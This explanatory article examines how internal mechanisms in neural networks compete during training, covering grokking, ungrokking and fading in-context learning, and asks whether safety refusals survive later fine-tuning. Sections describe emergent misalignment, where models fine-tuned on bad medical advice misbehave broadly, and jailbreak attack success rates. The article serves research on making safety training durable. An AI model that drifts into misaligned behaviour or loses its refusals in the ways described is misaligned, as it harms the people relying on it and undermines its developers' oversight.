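# Competition between mechanisms in neural networks and the durability of safety training

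## Mechanisms inside a network and the stages of training

A trained neural network can contain several internal ways of producing the same behaviour, called mechanisms, and further training can change which mechanism determines the network's output. Developers train large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests or to act on intended values (safety training). They often then train the models further in mathematics, coding or general helpfulness. If this causes a different mechanism to determine the output, the refusals may weaken even if nobody intended this. Researchers have studied such changes in networks small enough to analyse in detail and in full language models, whose inner workings they can only partly trace.

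### Weights, activations and loss

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of weights, which stay fixed while it answers a question. Activations are the intermediate values in the calculation, and they vary with the input. The calculation runs through a stack of layers, each of which works on the activations from the layer before.

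A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities, so raising one token's logit makes that token more likely. The model writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. It refuses by the same process, giving a token such as "Sorry" a higher logit than one such as "Sure" at the start of its answer.

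Nearly all of these models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write the activations h after layer ℓ as

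h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the running total once the attention heads have added their share. Every head and every MLP adds to one shared total, so several lines of computation can run side by side and contribute to the same logits.

Training sets the weights. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the training data; for a language model it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, which small change would lower the loss, changes all the weights a little in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. Many training runs also use weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the two together as

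total loss = prediction loss + α · ½‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Once a network gets its training examples right, larger weights still lower the prediction loss, because they make the right answers more confident, but they raise the penalty. A mechanism that produces large logits from small weights is therefore cheap to keep.

### Why two mechanisms can fit the same data

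Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the organised activations and transformations that together produce a particular behaviour. A circuit describes a mechanism as a subset of the network's components, such as certain attention heads and MLPs, and the connections that carry information between them. Varma and colleagues use "circuit" more loosely, for any internal mechanism that maps inputs to logits. Both usages refer to a part of the network's computation that turns inputs into a particular kind of output.

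Suppose a network learns addition from a thousand worked sums. It could store the thousand answers, or it could compute the sum. Both methods are perfect on the training examples, and since the prediction loss depends on those examples alone, it cannot separate them. They come apart on a sum that was not among the thousand, where only the computing method is reliable. (The delayed change from stored answers to a general rule has the name grokking.)

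The same ambiguity affects values. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of chat transcripts in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. A model trained on them could learn a preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or only a few opinions about cheese. The difference would matter when the model is asked about art or economic policy. Refusals are ambiguous in the same way. A model that declines every harmful request in its training set may be responding to the harm or to typical wordings, and a harmful request in an unusual wording would distinguish the two cases.

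Nor does a network have to settle on one mechanism. In a deliberately simple model, Varma and colleagues write the logits as a weighted sum,

o(x) = w_G · o_G(x) + w_M · o_M(x)

with o_G for the general rule, o_M for the memorised answers, and w_G and w_M for their strengths. On training inputs both terms favour the same answer. Strength can move from one term to the other, then, with no visible change in behaviour on the training data, while the answers to new inputs flip.

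In a real network, the strength of a mechanism is spread over many weights rather than set by a separate control, and two mechanisms may share parts. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports such sharing between two rival strategies in one transformer. Mechanisms are also hard to list completely. Barez and colleagues caution that an analysis may find one real causal path to a behaviour and miss others, so it is hard to tell whether that path is the mechanism or one of several.

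### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage starts with the weights from the previous one. *Olmo 3*, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data for every stage.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is poor at using that knowledge on request. Midtraining, an optional stage, keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more selective set of documents. For Olmo 3, this set contained 100 billion tokens, with a large share of code, mathematics and question answering.

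Post-training covers the later stages that shape how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts. Preference training uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has judged one better than the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the classic form, in which developers train a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. Comparisons suit qualities such as harmlessness and tone, for which nobody can write down a single correct response. In reinforcement learning (RL) more generally, the model's own attempts are scored, for example by checking a mathematical answer, running tests on code or using a judging model, and training makes high-scoring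 attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that such training can only reinforce attempts the model already makes. RL should therefore mostly strengthen or weaken existing mechanisms, though new ones may still form as successful attempts accumulate.

The order of training stages varies. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes training the team's largest model by RL in five separate domains, merging the five results into one model and finishing with supervised fine-tuning. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training. Developers of commercial systems seldom run the preference pipeline just once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how they keep revising preference data, safety policies and reward models.

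Most safety training happens during post-training, as *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) observes, although some developers now start earlier. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment midtraining as further training of a base model on documents about the facts, rules or motivations that should guide its later behaviour. These documents read like ordinary pretraining text, with no user or assistant turns. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spreads its safety training over several stages. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) lists synthetic documents about the company's constitution for the model, supervised examples of good responses, and RL. Anthropic says that post-training for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aims to produce an effective assistant whose behaviour fits that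 constitution, so helpfulness and values are both goals of that stage.

Olmo 3 shows how safety and capability training can alternate in practice. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, safety accounts for about 86,000 of the 2.25 million SFT examples, just under 4 per cent, and about 12,000 of the 200,000 DPO prompts. The final stage, RL, uses roughly 105,000 prompts in instruction following, mathematics, coding and general chat. It has no safety category, though the chat prompts may include some safety requests. The last changes to the weights therefore come almost entirely from capability training.

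Training can also continue after release. A company may fine-tune a finished model on its own documents, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Much of this work uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds 16.8 million weights, an add-on of rank 16 has about 131,000, less than 1 per cent. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly. Full fine-tuning changes W itself, so the original can be recovered only from a saved copy. Baines and colleagues use both methods, updating all the weights in midtraining and using LoRA for the last fine-tuning stage.

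### Measuring whether a model still refuses

Researchers usually measure safety by attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A lower rate means a safer model. The rate depends on the requests, any rewording meant to get round the model's refusals (a jailbreak), the model's settings, and the human or automatic judge that decides whether an answer counts as harmful.

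The measured rate of harmful answers also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If a model answers a given request 2 per cent of the time, fifty independent tries produce at least one answer with a probability of about 64 per cent, so the same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and if the requests and the judge measure those quantities accurately. A before-and-after comparison in one study, with the same requests and the same judge, comes much closer to meeting these conditions than a comparison of figures from different studies. Even then, a low rate can mislead, because a model that further training has damaged so badly that it rambles will give few harmful answers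 for reasons unrelated to its safety training.

### The argument for displacement

With this vocabulary the worry about later training fits into five steps.

1. A trained network can hold several mechanisms that fit its training data.
2. Further training shifts weight between mechanisms.
3. Safety training installs one mechanism among many.
4. Training continues after safety training.
5. Later training may therefore displace the safety mechanism, so that something else decides how the model responds to a harmful request.

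The four premises are all empirical, but they need different kinds of evidence. Published training recipes are enough to show that training continues after safety training, though developers could change this by mixing safety examples into every stage. Showing that mechanisms coexist, and that weight moves between them, requires experiments that look inside networks, which are far easier to do on small networks. The weakest premise is that safety training installs *one* mechanism. It might produce several overlapping mechanisms or slightly adjust many existing ones, in which case there would be no single mechanism to displace.

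It follows that later training may displace the safety mechanism, but how likely this is and how far it goes are empirical questions that the premises do not settle. Gradient descent changes weights to lower the loss on the current data, so if those data contain no harmful requests, the prediction loss neither rewards nor penalises the safety mechanism. Training could still damage it by changing weights it shares with mechanisms used on the new data. Weight decay could also weaken the mechanism, since it shrinks weights whether or not they are in use, but the effect is small in a short fine-tuning run. With a step size of 0.00001 and a penalty strength of 0.1, a thousand steps of plain gradient descent shrink an unused weight by about 0.1 per cent. Under LoRA the frozen weights do not shrink at all. If a brief fine-tuning run on harmless data does remove a model's refusals, shared weights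 are a more likely explanation than weight decay.

Displacement can also be partial. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how much safety training persists by comparing a model trained for safety and then helpfulness with models trained for only one of the two. Persistence is 0 if the model trained for both is no safer than the helpfulness-only model, and 1 if it is as safe as the safety-only model.

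### What takes over, and what is left behind

When a model begins to answer requests that it used to refuse, later training may have built a new mechanism, such as a habit of carrying out any instruction phrased like those in a coding dataset, or an older mechanism may have returned. Pretraining leaves a model able to continue almost any kind of text, including harmful instructions. If safety training merely overrides that ability, weakening the override is enough to expose it.

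An attack success rate does not show whether a newer mechanism or a returning pretrained one is responsible, and the two call for different precautions. If a newer mechanism is responsible, the content of the later data deserves scrutiny. If a pretrained mechanism has returned, even harmless data might have caused it, and the remedy may lie in what the model learned before post-training. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that some of Claude's past misbehaviour was of the second kind, with the model falling back on expectations about AI characters from pretraining where safety training left gaps. Comparing the altered model with its base model can help distinguish the two cases, because behaviour that the base model never showed under any prompt is hard to attribute to a returning mechanism.

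A mechanism that loses the competition may be suppressed or erased. A suppressed mechanism is still present in the weights and can be recovered easily, with a handful of training examples or an intervention on the activations, whereas an erased one has to be learned again. In the weighted sum of Varma and colleagues, a suppressed mechanism has a small strength above zero and an erased one has a strength of zero. Their analysis allows both outcomes, depending on how steeply a mechanism's output grows with its weights. The distinction is less sharp in a large model, where "easily" might mean ten examples or ten thousand. Catastrophic forgetting is the standard name for the sharp loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on something new. The term describes only the drop in performance, so the skill may be either suppressed or erased.

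Suppression can help or hurt a developer, depending on what is suppressed. If a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, the developer would prefer that its refusals were suppressed rather than erased, since a little training would restore them. But the developer would want the model's ability to write harmful instructions to be erased, because an ability that safety training only suppressed can return.

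## A general rule that replaces memorised answers

Arithmetic on a clock face provides the clearest case of one mechanism displacing another. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, so 100 + 20 makes 7. There are only 12,769 such sums (113 × 113), so a researcher can train a small network on some of them and test it on all the rest. Early in training, the network gets every training sum right and most of the others wrong. If training continues on the same sums, thousands of passes later the network starts to get the others right as well, and its accuracy on them ends close to 100 per cent. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this effect, called grokking, in 2021. A different mechanism now produces the network's answers to the training sums, though the answers themselves and the training data have stayed the same.

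### How the switch happens

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the sums (about 3,800) for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. It answered the unseen sums correctly after about 10,000 epochs. They then used the finished weights to work out how it adds.

The network represents each number as a point on a circle, by the sine and cosine of an angle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, which the attention and MLP layers do with school trigonometry:

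cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

For each candidate answer c, the last step produces a logit that is close, up to an overall scale, to a sum of cosines,

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)), with w_k = 2πk/113

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. A single frequency k would hardly be enough, since some wrong answer always scores 0.998. But that wrong answer differs for each frequency, so summing the cosines separates the correct answer from the others. This network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Nanda and colleagues found that deleting any one of these from the logits raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything else reduced it by 70 per cent.

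Once they knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much each mechanism contributed in copies of the network from earlier in training. The restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the logits, which isolates the rule. The excluded loss removes only those five and is measured on the training sums, which shows how well the memorised answers work alone.

The network memorised the training answers until about epoch 1,400. The excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, and the network did not use the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, a phase Nanda and colleagues call circuit formation, the excluded loss rose again as the training answers increasingly depended on the rule, yet the loss on unseen sums stayed high. In the clean-up phase, from 9,400 to 14,000, the weights shrank sharply, the memorising components disappeared, and the loss on unseen sums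 suddenly dropped.

So the rule grew inside the network for some 8,000 epochs without showing in the ordinary scores. Scores on unseen sums jumped only once the memorised answers, which produce wrong outputs on those sums, had shrunk. Anyone who tested behaviour alone at epoch 9,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

By the end of training, the memorised answers seem to have been erased rather than suppressed. Deleting the five frequencies makes the network do badly even on sums it had once memorised. Measuring how fast it relearns those answers would be a stricter test.

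He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found a similar sequence in addition modulo 23, with a difference that matters for the explanation. The weights kept growing while the loss on unseen sums fell, and weight decay became the dominant force only from about step 10,000. Before then, it was already pruning the weaker frequencies in each neuron (a single unit of the MLP).

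### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues attribute the removal of a mechanism that already gets every training sum right to the penalty on large weights. Two mechanisms that are both perfect on the training data can still differ in efficiency, the size of the logits a mechanism produces for a given size of weights. If the rule is more efficient than the memorised answers, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the memorisation, while accuracy on the training sums stays at 100 per cent.

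The rule must also be slower to learn than the memorised answers, or there would be no delay. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one for the rule and one for the memorised answers, whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. They first made the rule more efficient, with half the weight norm of the memorised answers, but slower to learn. It began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then took over. When they instead gave the rule twice the norm of the memorised answers, it never grew. When the rule was efficient and both tables learned equally fast, the loss on unseen inputs fell together with the training loss, so there was no grokking. In this simulation, the mechanism that is learned faster is stronger at first, but the more efficient one is stronger at the end.

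### How much of the loser remains

The same simplified model can show whether the less efficient mechanism disappears or only weakens. Here w_G and w_M are again the strengths of the rule and the memorised answers, while P_G and P_M are the weight norms they need at a strength of 1. In a simple network of κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so a strength of w requires weights w^(1/κ) times as large. The penalty is then proportional to

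cost = (w_G^(1/κ) · P_G)² + (w_M^(1/κ) · P_M)²

Both mechanisms give the same logits on the training data, so the prediction loss depends only on the sum w_G + w_M. Suppose that sum is fixed at 1, with P_G = 1 and P_M = 2.

With κ = 1, the cost is w_G² + 4(1 − w_G)². Its slope, 2w_G − 8(1 − w_G), is zero at w_G = 0.8, so the cost is lowest when the rule gets 0.8 and the memory gets 0.2. That split has a cost of 0.80, compared with 1 for the rule alone and 4 for the memory alone. With κ = 4, the cost becomes √w_G + 4√(1 − w_G). The same split now has a cost of 2.68. The rule alone still has a cost of 1, which is now the lowest of any split.

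Varma and colleagues prove the general case. Under ordinary weight decay, if κ is 2 or more, every mechanism less efficient than the best has a strength of exactly zero. If κ is below 2, the strengths are proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). For κ = 1 this is P^(−2), which gives a ratio of 4 to 1, so the strengths are again 0.8 and 0.2. Their simulation used κ = 1.2.

| κ | Strength of the rule | Strength of the memory | Cost |
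|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

When κ = 4, the memory alone has a cost of 4. Moving 1 per cent of the strength to the rule raises the cost to 4.08, even though a complete switch would cut it by three-quarters. A mechanism that is already in place can therefore have an advantage unrelated to its efficiency. It is unclear how far this applies to real networks, because a transformer has no single value of κ and several of its mechanisms may share parts.

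### The critical dataset size

Memorising becomes more expensive as the training set grows, because every new sum is another answer to store. The rule already gives the right answer to the new sum and needs no extra weight for it. Suppose, for simplicity, that each stored answer adds the same amount s to the squared norm of the memorising mechanism. With D training examples,

P_M² = s · D

while P_G² stays constant, and the two mechanisms are equally efficient when

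D_crit = P_G² / s

This is the critical dataset size, above which the rule has a smaller penalty than memorising and below which the reverse is true. The straight line is only an illustration; Varma and colleagues' argument requires only that P_M increase with D. The strength of weight decay, α, multiplies both penalties equally, so it doesn't affect which is smaller. Stronger weight decay should speed up the switch but leave the critical size unchanged.

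To check the premise, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one of the two mechanisms. For memorisation, they used networks trained on random labels, which follow no rule and so can only be memorised. For the rule, they used networks that had large training sets and relied on the trigonometric method for more than 95 per cent of the size of their logits. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce logits of a given size, but the networks with the rule did not. Individual runs varied a good deal, and the most efficient memorising networks needed smaller weights than the networks with the rule to produce logits of the same size.

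### Losing the rule again

If efficiency decides the outcome, shrinking the training set should reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they had learned the rule, and then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the sums outside it fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. They call this ungrokking. The drop was sharp and, as predicted, occurred at almost the same subset size for different strengths of weight decay. Nine other tasks gave similar results, although on a few of them that size varied with weight decay.

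Every sum in the subset used for ungrokking was in the original training set, and the rule already answers it correctly. This differs from the usual form of catastrophic forgetting. The rule disappears because the remaining data allow a more efficient way to produce the same answers. A mechanism that took over late in training can therefore be lost, depending on the data that follow. In principle, a safety mechanism could be lost the same way without a single harmful example in the later data, given enough training and a more efficient substitute.

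Near the critical size, the theory allows either one mechanism to take over completely or both to survive at comparable strength. To find out which happens, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six ended in what they call semi-grokking, a delayed rise to partial accuracy on unseen sums, which reached 83 per cent in the example they show. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for a long time before it changed. One network with 1,532 training sums stayed at about 55 per cent for 10 million epochs, then rose to 100 per cent as its weight norm suddenly dropped, perhaps because gradient descent had found a still more efficient version of the rule. Six runs in 200 are weak evidence that a mixture can last, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalised fully with more training.

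The network's starting point also matters. A network that began from random weights reached about 70 per cent on unseen sums with roughly 2,000 training sums. Networks that began with the rule still scored about 70 per cent after further training on only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification. This is one of the paper's more encouraging details for anyone who hopes that a trained behaviour will last, because keeping the rule took about half the data, or less, that a new network needed to reach the same score.

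### Competition among frequencies

The rule emerges from a competition between frequencies. Addition modulo 113 allows 56 frequencies, and the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed ended up using only five. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tracked the frequencies from the start of training in small networks with strong weight decay. All of them were present in the random starting weights, but only three to five remained after training.

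The starting weights strongly influence which frequencies survive. Across repeated runs, a frequency's survival rate correlated with its initial strength at 0.85. When Ding and colleagues strengthened one frequency well above the others before training, it survived almost every time. A simple classifier that used only initial strength and early growth separated survivors from the rest with 83.8 per cent accuracy. A related proof by He and colleagues covers a simplified network with small starting weights. In that network, the frequencies in each neuron grow independently, and the one with the largest starting magnitude and the best alignment between its input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others until it dominates.

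A head start may matter so much among these frequencies because they all serve the same method. It mattered less between the general rule and the memorised answers, since the rule replaced them even though they were well ahead. The surviving frequencies can also work together. Ding and colleagues found that one frequency could not do the task alone, that two still left a considerable loss, and that three brought it close to zero. Wider networks kept more frequencies. In the 512-neuron network of He and colleagues, each neuron settled on a single frequency, while the network as a whole retained all 11 that its modulus allows. If safety training likewise leaves several partly redundant mechanisms, later training would have to weaken more than one of them to change the model's behaviour.

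### How much depends on weight decay

Grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, so Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect gradient descent has a similar but weaker tendency of its own. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites networks that learned modular addition with no weight decay while their weights grew.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, go further and reject weight decay and shrinking weights as the primary explanation. Their main evidence is from distillation, in which a new network learns to match the full output probabilities of one that already has the rule. Distilled networks learned the rule from 20 per cent of the sums, without weight decay and while their weight norms rose. Ordinary training on the same share failed even after 30,000 iterations. But their networks trained without distillation or weight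 decay did not grok within 15,000 iterations, so the experiments are better evidence about a richer training signal than about ordinary grokking. Their figure of 25 per cent for the critical dataset size also reflects short training, since the network with 1,532 sums learned the rule from only 12 per cent of the data after 18 million epochs.

In a more direct experiment, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) rescaled the weights after every step to hold their norm at a chosen level. The network grokked at every level, but the delay grew exponentially with the norm. By their formula, raising the norm by 10 per cent of its usual value at grokking roughly doubles the delay. This agrees with *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), which tracked 14 runs with a real delay between memorising and generalising. The norm fell during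 that delay in all 14, and the speed of the fall predicted when a network would grok, but the norm at the moment of memorising did not.

On this evidence, weight norm mainly affects how long the switch takes. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes this effect to the size of each update relative to the weights, a ratio that rises when the weights shrink, so the norm may matter only indirectly. Truong and colleagues found that the relationship changed in networks with layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations so that larger weights no longer mean larger outputs. Modern language models use this step or a close relative of it, so the size of their weights is a poorer guide to the strength of a mechanism.

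### Narrow and general misalignment

One language-model experiment comes close to testing whether training also favours the more efficient solution outside arithmetic. Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers in one domain often makes it misbehave in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 48-layer model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. The training examples fit two solutions, giving bad advice only about medicine or behaving badly in general, and the model learned the general one.

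The narrow solution was hard to obtain. When Soligo and colleagues mixed in good advice from other domains, general misalignment fell to zero only once the bad medical advice was diluted to about one part in twelve, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time. They succeeded by adding a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities move from those of the original model, for questions outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

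To compare the two solutions, they trained a narrow and a general version of three small add-ons to one middle layer: a steering vector, which adds a fixed quantity to the activations, and LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. To test efficiency, they rescaled each add-on to a range of sizes and measured the loss on the medical examples. The narrow add-ons usually needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than that of the general ones. To test stability, they mixed noise into the learned weights, and the narrow solution deteriorated faster in all three pairs. Finally, when they continued training narrow models without the KL penalty, the models returned to general misalignment.

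The result fits the efficiency account, but efficiency was not the general solution's only advantage. In the theorem of Varma and colleagues, the competing mechanisms fit the training data equally well, and only the penalty on weights separates them. Here the general solution also fit the medical examples better, so gradient descent could have moved towards it even without weight decay. One commenter on the post suggested that this is because a model that gives bad advice about everything doesn't have to determine whether each question is medical. A model that gives bad advice only about medicine does, and any uncertainty lowers the probability it assigns to the bad answer. Another commenter objected that the narrow models had trained under an extra penalty, which would be expected to worsen their fit to the medical examples. That objection weakens the comparison of losses, but it does not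 explain why the models left the narrow solution once the penalty was removed.

Efficiency also means something slightly different here, because Soligo and colleagues measured only the add-on, whereas the measure for the arithmetic networks includes all of a mechanism's weights. A small add-on can have a large effect if pretraining has already built most of what it relies on, in this case a broad representation of bad behaviour. Which solution is efficient would then depend on the model's earlier training as much as on the fine-tuning data.

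The experiment also produced a clear case of suppression. Some models trained with a weaker KL penalty showed no general misalignment until Soligo and colleagues scaled up the weights the models had learned. The general solution was already present in these models, but it was too weak to affect their answers.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution without any such penalty. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed during a run. No schedule gave meaningfully better behaviour on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with the general solution being easier to reach, though the runs may all have reached similar solutions.

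Emergent misalignment is hard to measure reliably, however. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length. After matching the lengths, the researchers could push the models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Before concluding that one solution is more stable than another, researchers therefore need to check whether such superficial features of the data explain the difference.

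### From arithmetic to fine-tuning

These small networks differ from language-model fine-tuning most in the amount of weight decay. In the run that Nanda and colleagues analysed, a step size of 0.001 and a penalty strength of 1 shrank an unused weight by 0.1 per cent at every step, whereas the thousand-step fine-tuning run in the earlier calculation shrinks it by 0.1 per cent in total. Over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, weight decay alone would have shrunk a weight to about 0.03 per cent of its original size. Brief fine-tuning gives weight decay too little time to replace one mechanism with another, so if a model quickly stops refusing, the prediction loss must be the main cause. Pretraining, however, runs long enough for weight decay to have a large effect.

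Language also lacks a simple competition between one slow, efficient rule and one fast, inefficient memory. Varma and colleagues expect a language model to contain many mechanisms that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed, so a change from one to another need not produce a sudden jump. Efficiency is harder to define when no mechanism fits the training data perfectly, and weight norm is only one constraint, alongside limited room in the activations and interference between mechanisms. Still, they suggested that efficiency might explain why, in some transformers, the ability to learn from examples in the prompt fades without weight decay but stays strong with it.

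## Learning from the prompt that appears and then fades

In in-context learning, a model uses examples in the prompt to carry out a task, with no change to its weights. Given a few film reviews marked "A" or "B", a language model can work out which letter stands for praise and mark the next review accordingly. In-weights learning uses associations stored in the weights during training, such as the link between a character and its usual label. Often both methods give the right answer. During training, stored associations can replace in-context learning, which is the more general method. This is the reverse of grokking, in which a general rule replaces stored answers.

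*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that in-context learning appeared and then faded in 12-layer transformers trained to label handwritten characters. Each training sequence held eight labelled drawings and an unlabelled one, the query. Three of the eight showed the same character as the query, and each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or remember it. To test in-context learning alone, the researchers gave familiar characters the arbitrary labels 0 and 1. Accuracy on this test rose well above chance and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked.

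In-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with more character classes and with wider networks. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. Extra width did not reliably improve in-context learning when the data allowed no other strategy, which suggests that width helped by reducing competition for room in the activations. Weight decay kept in-context learning strong for the length of these runs, but the networks that retained in-context learning did little or no in-weights learning.

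### The 2025 experiment

Those results suggested competition but didn't show which parts of the network were involved. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, by several of the same researchers, reproduced the fading in a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. The transformer learned 12,800 character classes from 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence had two labelled drawings and a query. One of the two drawings always showed the same character as the query, but usually in a different drawing of it.

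Suppose that character X has the label 24 throughout training and character Y has the label 25. Four tests, each with a drawing of X as the query, separate the possible strategies:

| Test | Labelled drawings in the prompt | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | X is 0, Y is 1 | Only the prompt can supply the answer, 0 |
| In-weights | Neither X nor the label 24 appears | Only a stored association can supply the answer, 24 |
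| Hybrid | Another character has the label 24 | A stored association can pick 24 from the labels on offer |
| Flipped labels | X is 25, Y is 24 | 25 follows the prompt, 24 follows training |

The flipped-label test is the most useful for tracking a change of strategy, because the two strategies give different answers. A network that always follows the prompt scores 100 per cent, and one that always follows the trained pairing scores 0.

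In-context learning appeared first and soon dominated, and the flipped-label score peaked. The network had both strategies from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. Over that period the score fell, passing 50 per cent when the two strategies were equally strong, and it eventually reached zero.

The winning strategy was a hybrid that the researchers call context-constrained in-weights learning. The network remembers which label belongs to the query but can produce it only by copying it from the prompt. Even in a run 16 times as long, it chose the right label on the in-weights test only 0.08 per cent of the time, against about 0.008 per cent for guessing among 12,800 labels. When the right label was somewhere in the prompt, the network picked it over the other one 98.7 per cent of the time.

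### One layer changes its role

An attention head at any position in the sequence divides a total weight of 1 among that position and the earlier ones, and copies information from wherever it puts the weight. Take the prompt "X, 24, Y, 25" followed by a new drawing of X. In-context learning works in three steps:

1. At each label, first-layer heads attend to the previous position and copy information about the drawing there. The position of label 24 now also holds information about X.
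2. At the query, second-layer heads look for a label whose copied drawing resembles the query. They find 24.
3. The same heads copy that label to the output.

Heads that perform the second and third steps are called induction heads. In the hybrid strategy, the second-layer heads still find a label that matches the query and copy it, but the first-layer heads at each label attend mostly to the label itself instead of the drawing before it. The researchers believe that these first-layer heads turn the label into a standard representation of its character, which the second layer can compare with the query, but they could not verify this directly. If the prompt swaps the labels so that the drawing of X comes before 25, the in-context strategy copies 25, while the hybrid strategy copies 24 because it does not use that pairing.

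The researchers located the change by swapping parts between saved copies of the network. They first took copies from throughout training and replaced each one's second layer and output weights with those of the finished network. Every copy behaved much as it had before, except those from the earliest stage, before the second-layer heads had formed. The finished second layer, by then part of the hybrid strategy, could still support in-context learning when combined with an earlier first layer.

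They then did the reverse, fixing the input weights and first layer at one point in training and taking the rest from later copies of the model. Behaviour barely changed from that point, so later changes to the second layer could not produce the switch by themselves. Because these swaps treat the input weights and first-layer heads as a unit, they cannot separate the effects of the two. The evidence that the heads themselves changed is that their attention moved from the previous position to the label's own.

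The words "suppressed" and "erased" are too coarse to describe what happened to in-context learning. It lost its first-layer part, while a different strategy kept using its second-layer part. A researcher who checked only for induction heads would have found them and might have wrongly concluded that the network still learned from the prompt. Researchers could make the same mistake with a safety mechanism if some of its parts also serve other behaviour.

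### Rivals that share a part

Sharing may also explain why in-context learning appeared at all, given that longer training removed it. The researchers trained a new network on data that only in-context learning could solve, because they reshuffled the pairing of characters and labels for every sequence. Its loss plateaued for a long time. When they supplied the second layer and output weights from the end of the original run, the network learned quickly. In-context learning was easier to acquire when training on a competing strategy could help form the weights that both used.

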